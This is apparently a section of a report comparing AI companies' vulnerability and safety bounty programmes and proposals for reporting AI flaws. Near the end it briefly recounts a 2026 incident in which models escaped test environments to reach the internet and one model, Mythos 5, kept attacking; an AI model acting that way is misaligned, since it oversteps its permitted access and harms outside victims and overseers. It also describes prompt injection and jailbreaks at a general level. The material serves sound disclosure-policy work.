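| Company | What it pays for | What it leaves out | Changes in 2025 and 2026 |
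|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Conventional security flaws, and attacks that take over another user's agent | Ordinary jailbreaks | Offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak on biological and chemical questions, and opened a separate safety bounty in March 2026 |
| Google | Attacks that make an AI product act against its user or leak the user's data | Jailbreaks and harmful content | Gave AI products their own programme in October 2025, with a basic top prize of $20,000 |
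| Anthropic | Conventional security flaws and, by invitation, universal jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that work only on isolated questions | Raised the top prize for universal jailbreaks to $25,000 in May 2025 |
| Microsoft | Flaws in its Copilot assistants that affect security | Prompt injection that affects only the person who wrote it | Began paying for moderate flaws in Copilot in February 2025, and widened its bounties to all its online services in December 2025 |

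These scopes depend mainly on whether an incident harms someone else, not on whether it was an accident or an attack. A jailbreak is deliberate, yet Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's standing programmes generally don't pay for one that affects only the person who wrote it. They do pay for a prompt injection that makes an assistant send another person's email to an attacker. Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's special contests also consider severity, and pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon.

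Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its bounty program because they need a different kind of repair. A security flaw usually has a definite fix, and a bounty rewards the first person to report the flaw. Harmful answers come from a model's training, so staff have to look for patterns across many reports and change the model over time. Google asks people to report these answers with the product's feedback button, which also sends the details staff need to reproduce them. The button is a sensible way to collect thousands of minor complaints, but a poor way to hear from someone who has found a serious problem, because feedback buttons seldom promise a reply.

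OpenAI's safety bounty shows how far the categories have shifted. It accepts reports of abuse and safety risks that are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense, but it focuses mainly on prompt injection against agents, which most writers count as a security problem. A reported attack has to work at least half the time, which would exclude a flaw that appears in one request in a million, even though the large bank imagined earlier would encounter it about a thousand times a year.

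The programmes' scopes also do not cover cases like Raine. Suppose a parent noticed in 2024 that a chatbot's safeguards weakened during long conversations. This is neither a conventional security flaw nor a universal jailbreak for weapons, and it harms only the user. The parent could have used the feedback button or written to a newspaper, but none of these programmes would have paid for the report, and a researcher who tested the problem systematically might have broken the terms of use.

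### One report for any kind of flaw

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies accept reports of any "flaw", meaning any condition of a system that leads to harm or breaks a policy. A flaw can concern safety, security or something else, such as bias, and the person reporting it doesn't have to know which.

They recommend that researchers submit reports on a standard form and follow agreed rules of good conduct, and that companies run broad disclosure programmes and promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. They also recommend a shared centre to pass each report on to every organisation it concerns, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

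The form keeps the distinctions that specialists need but moves them to a later stage. Everyone fills in the same basic fields, such as which system was involved, what it did and how to reproduce it. Further fields depend on whether the flaw has already caused real-world harm and whether a malicious person is involved. People reporting harm describe who suffered and how badly, while those reporting a vulnerability provide a demonstration. For a hazard without an attacker, they provide evidence of how often the problem occurs. The difference between these last two requirements is much like that between worst-case and average-case error, since one working example proves a vulnerability but is very little evidence of a rate.

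The 2026 break-ins support the idea of a shared centre. Anthropic, Google and Meta all used the same supplier, Irregular, and models from all three reached the internet from its tests by mistake. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI published its own case. If the first organisation to notice an open connection had sent a flaw report to everybody who used the same supplier, the others could have checked their tests at once. Whether the report was labelled "safety" or "security" would have mattered little. But somebody has to notice a flaw before it can be reported, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connections until late July.

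*From bugs to bypasses* (2025), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute, proposes something narrower. It discusses how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to "safeguard bypasses", which are ways of getting round the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. It suggests that a company first fix the weaknesses it already knows about, then define the scope of its disclosure programme clearly enough that outsiders can tell what counts as success. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce. The paper also warns that a programme takes staff time and does not by itself make a system secure.

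The British proposal applies security methods to a problem that the EU's Code of Practice puts under safety. It covers jailbreaks well, but it would not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in answer to a plain question, because no safeguard has been bypassed. Longpre and colleagues would accept reports of both problems on the same form.

### One channel or two

The best argument for a separate security channel is speed. Suppose a company receives 10,000 complaints about odd or offensive answers, and its staff can read 500 a day. A report that an agent is stealing passwords, placed at the end of that queue, will wait

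$$\frac{10{,}000}{500} = 20 \text{ days}$$

A security team with its own address can read a report the morning it arrives. Secrecy is another reason to handle security and safety reports separately. A published exploit makes attacks much easier, so security teams ask people to keep quiet until there is a fix. Safety researchers more often want to publish, so that users know about a danger and others can study it. Someone who applies one rule to both kinds of report will either expose users to attackers or hide risks from users. The two kinds also require different expertise, since someone who can trace an intruder through a network may not know how to answer a suicidal teenager.

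Those who prefer a single channel point out that a customer whose assistant has forwarded a private email can't tell whether a stranger planted an instruction or a colleague wrote a careless sentence. With two channels, the customer has to guess which one to use, and each team can close the report as the other's responsibility. Urgent reports can still move quickly through a single channel if the first question on the form is whether anyone is in danger or any system is being broken into now. If the answer is yes, staff handle the report first, and the company can restrict who sees it. Most of the advantages of a separate channel come from how staff handle a report after it arrives, so a company can keep those advantages without asking the public to sort reports.

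Anthropic's experience suggests that how an incident is classified should also stay open to revision. Its quick response in July meant the victims were notified within four days of finding the first incidents. But by the company's own account, that haste also led it to make a claim about what Claude believed that it later had to withdraw. If a security team had closed the case once the network was sealed, nobody would have tested why Mythos 5 kept attacking. The victims would have waited until September to change their passwords if alignment researchers had kept the case to themselves until they understood it.

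The two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July hadn't noticed the break-ins, so neither arrangement would have helped them raise the alarm themselves. They depended on Anthropic to read its own records and tell them.
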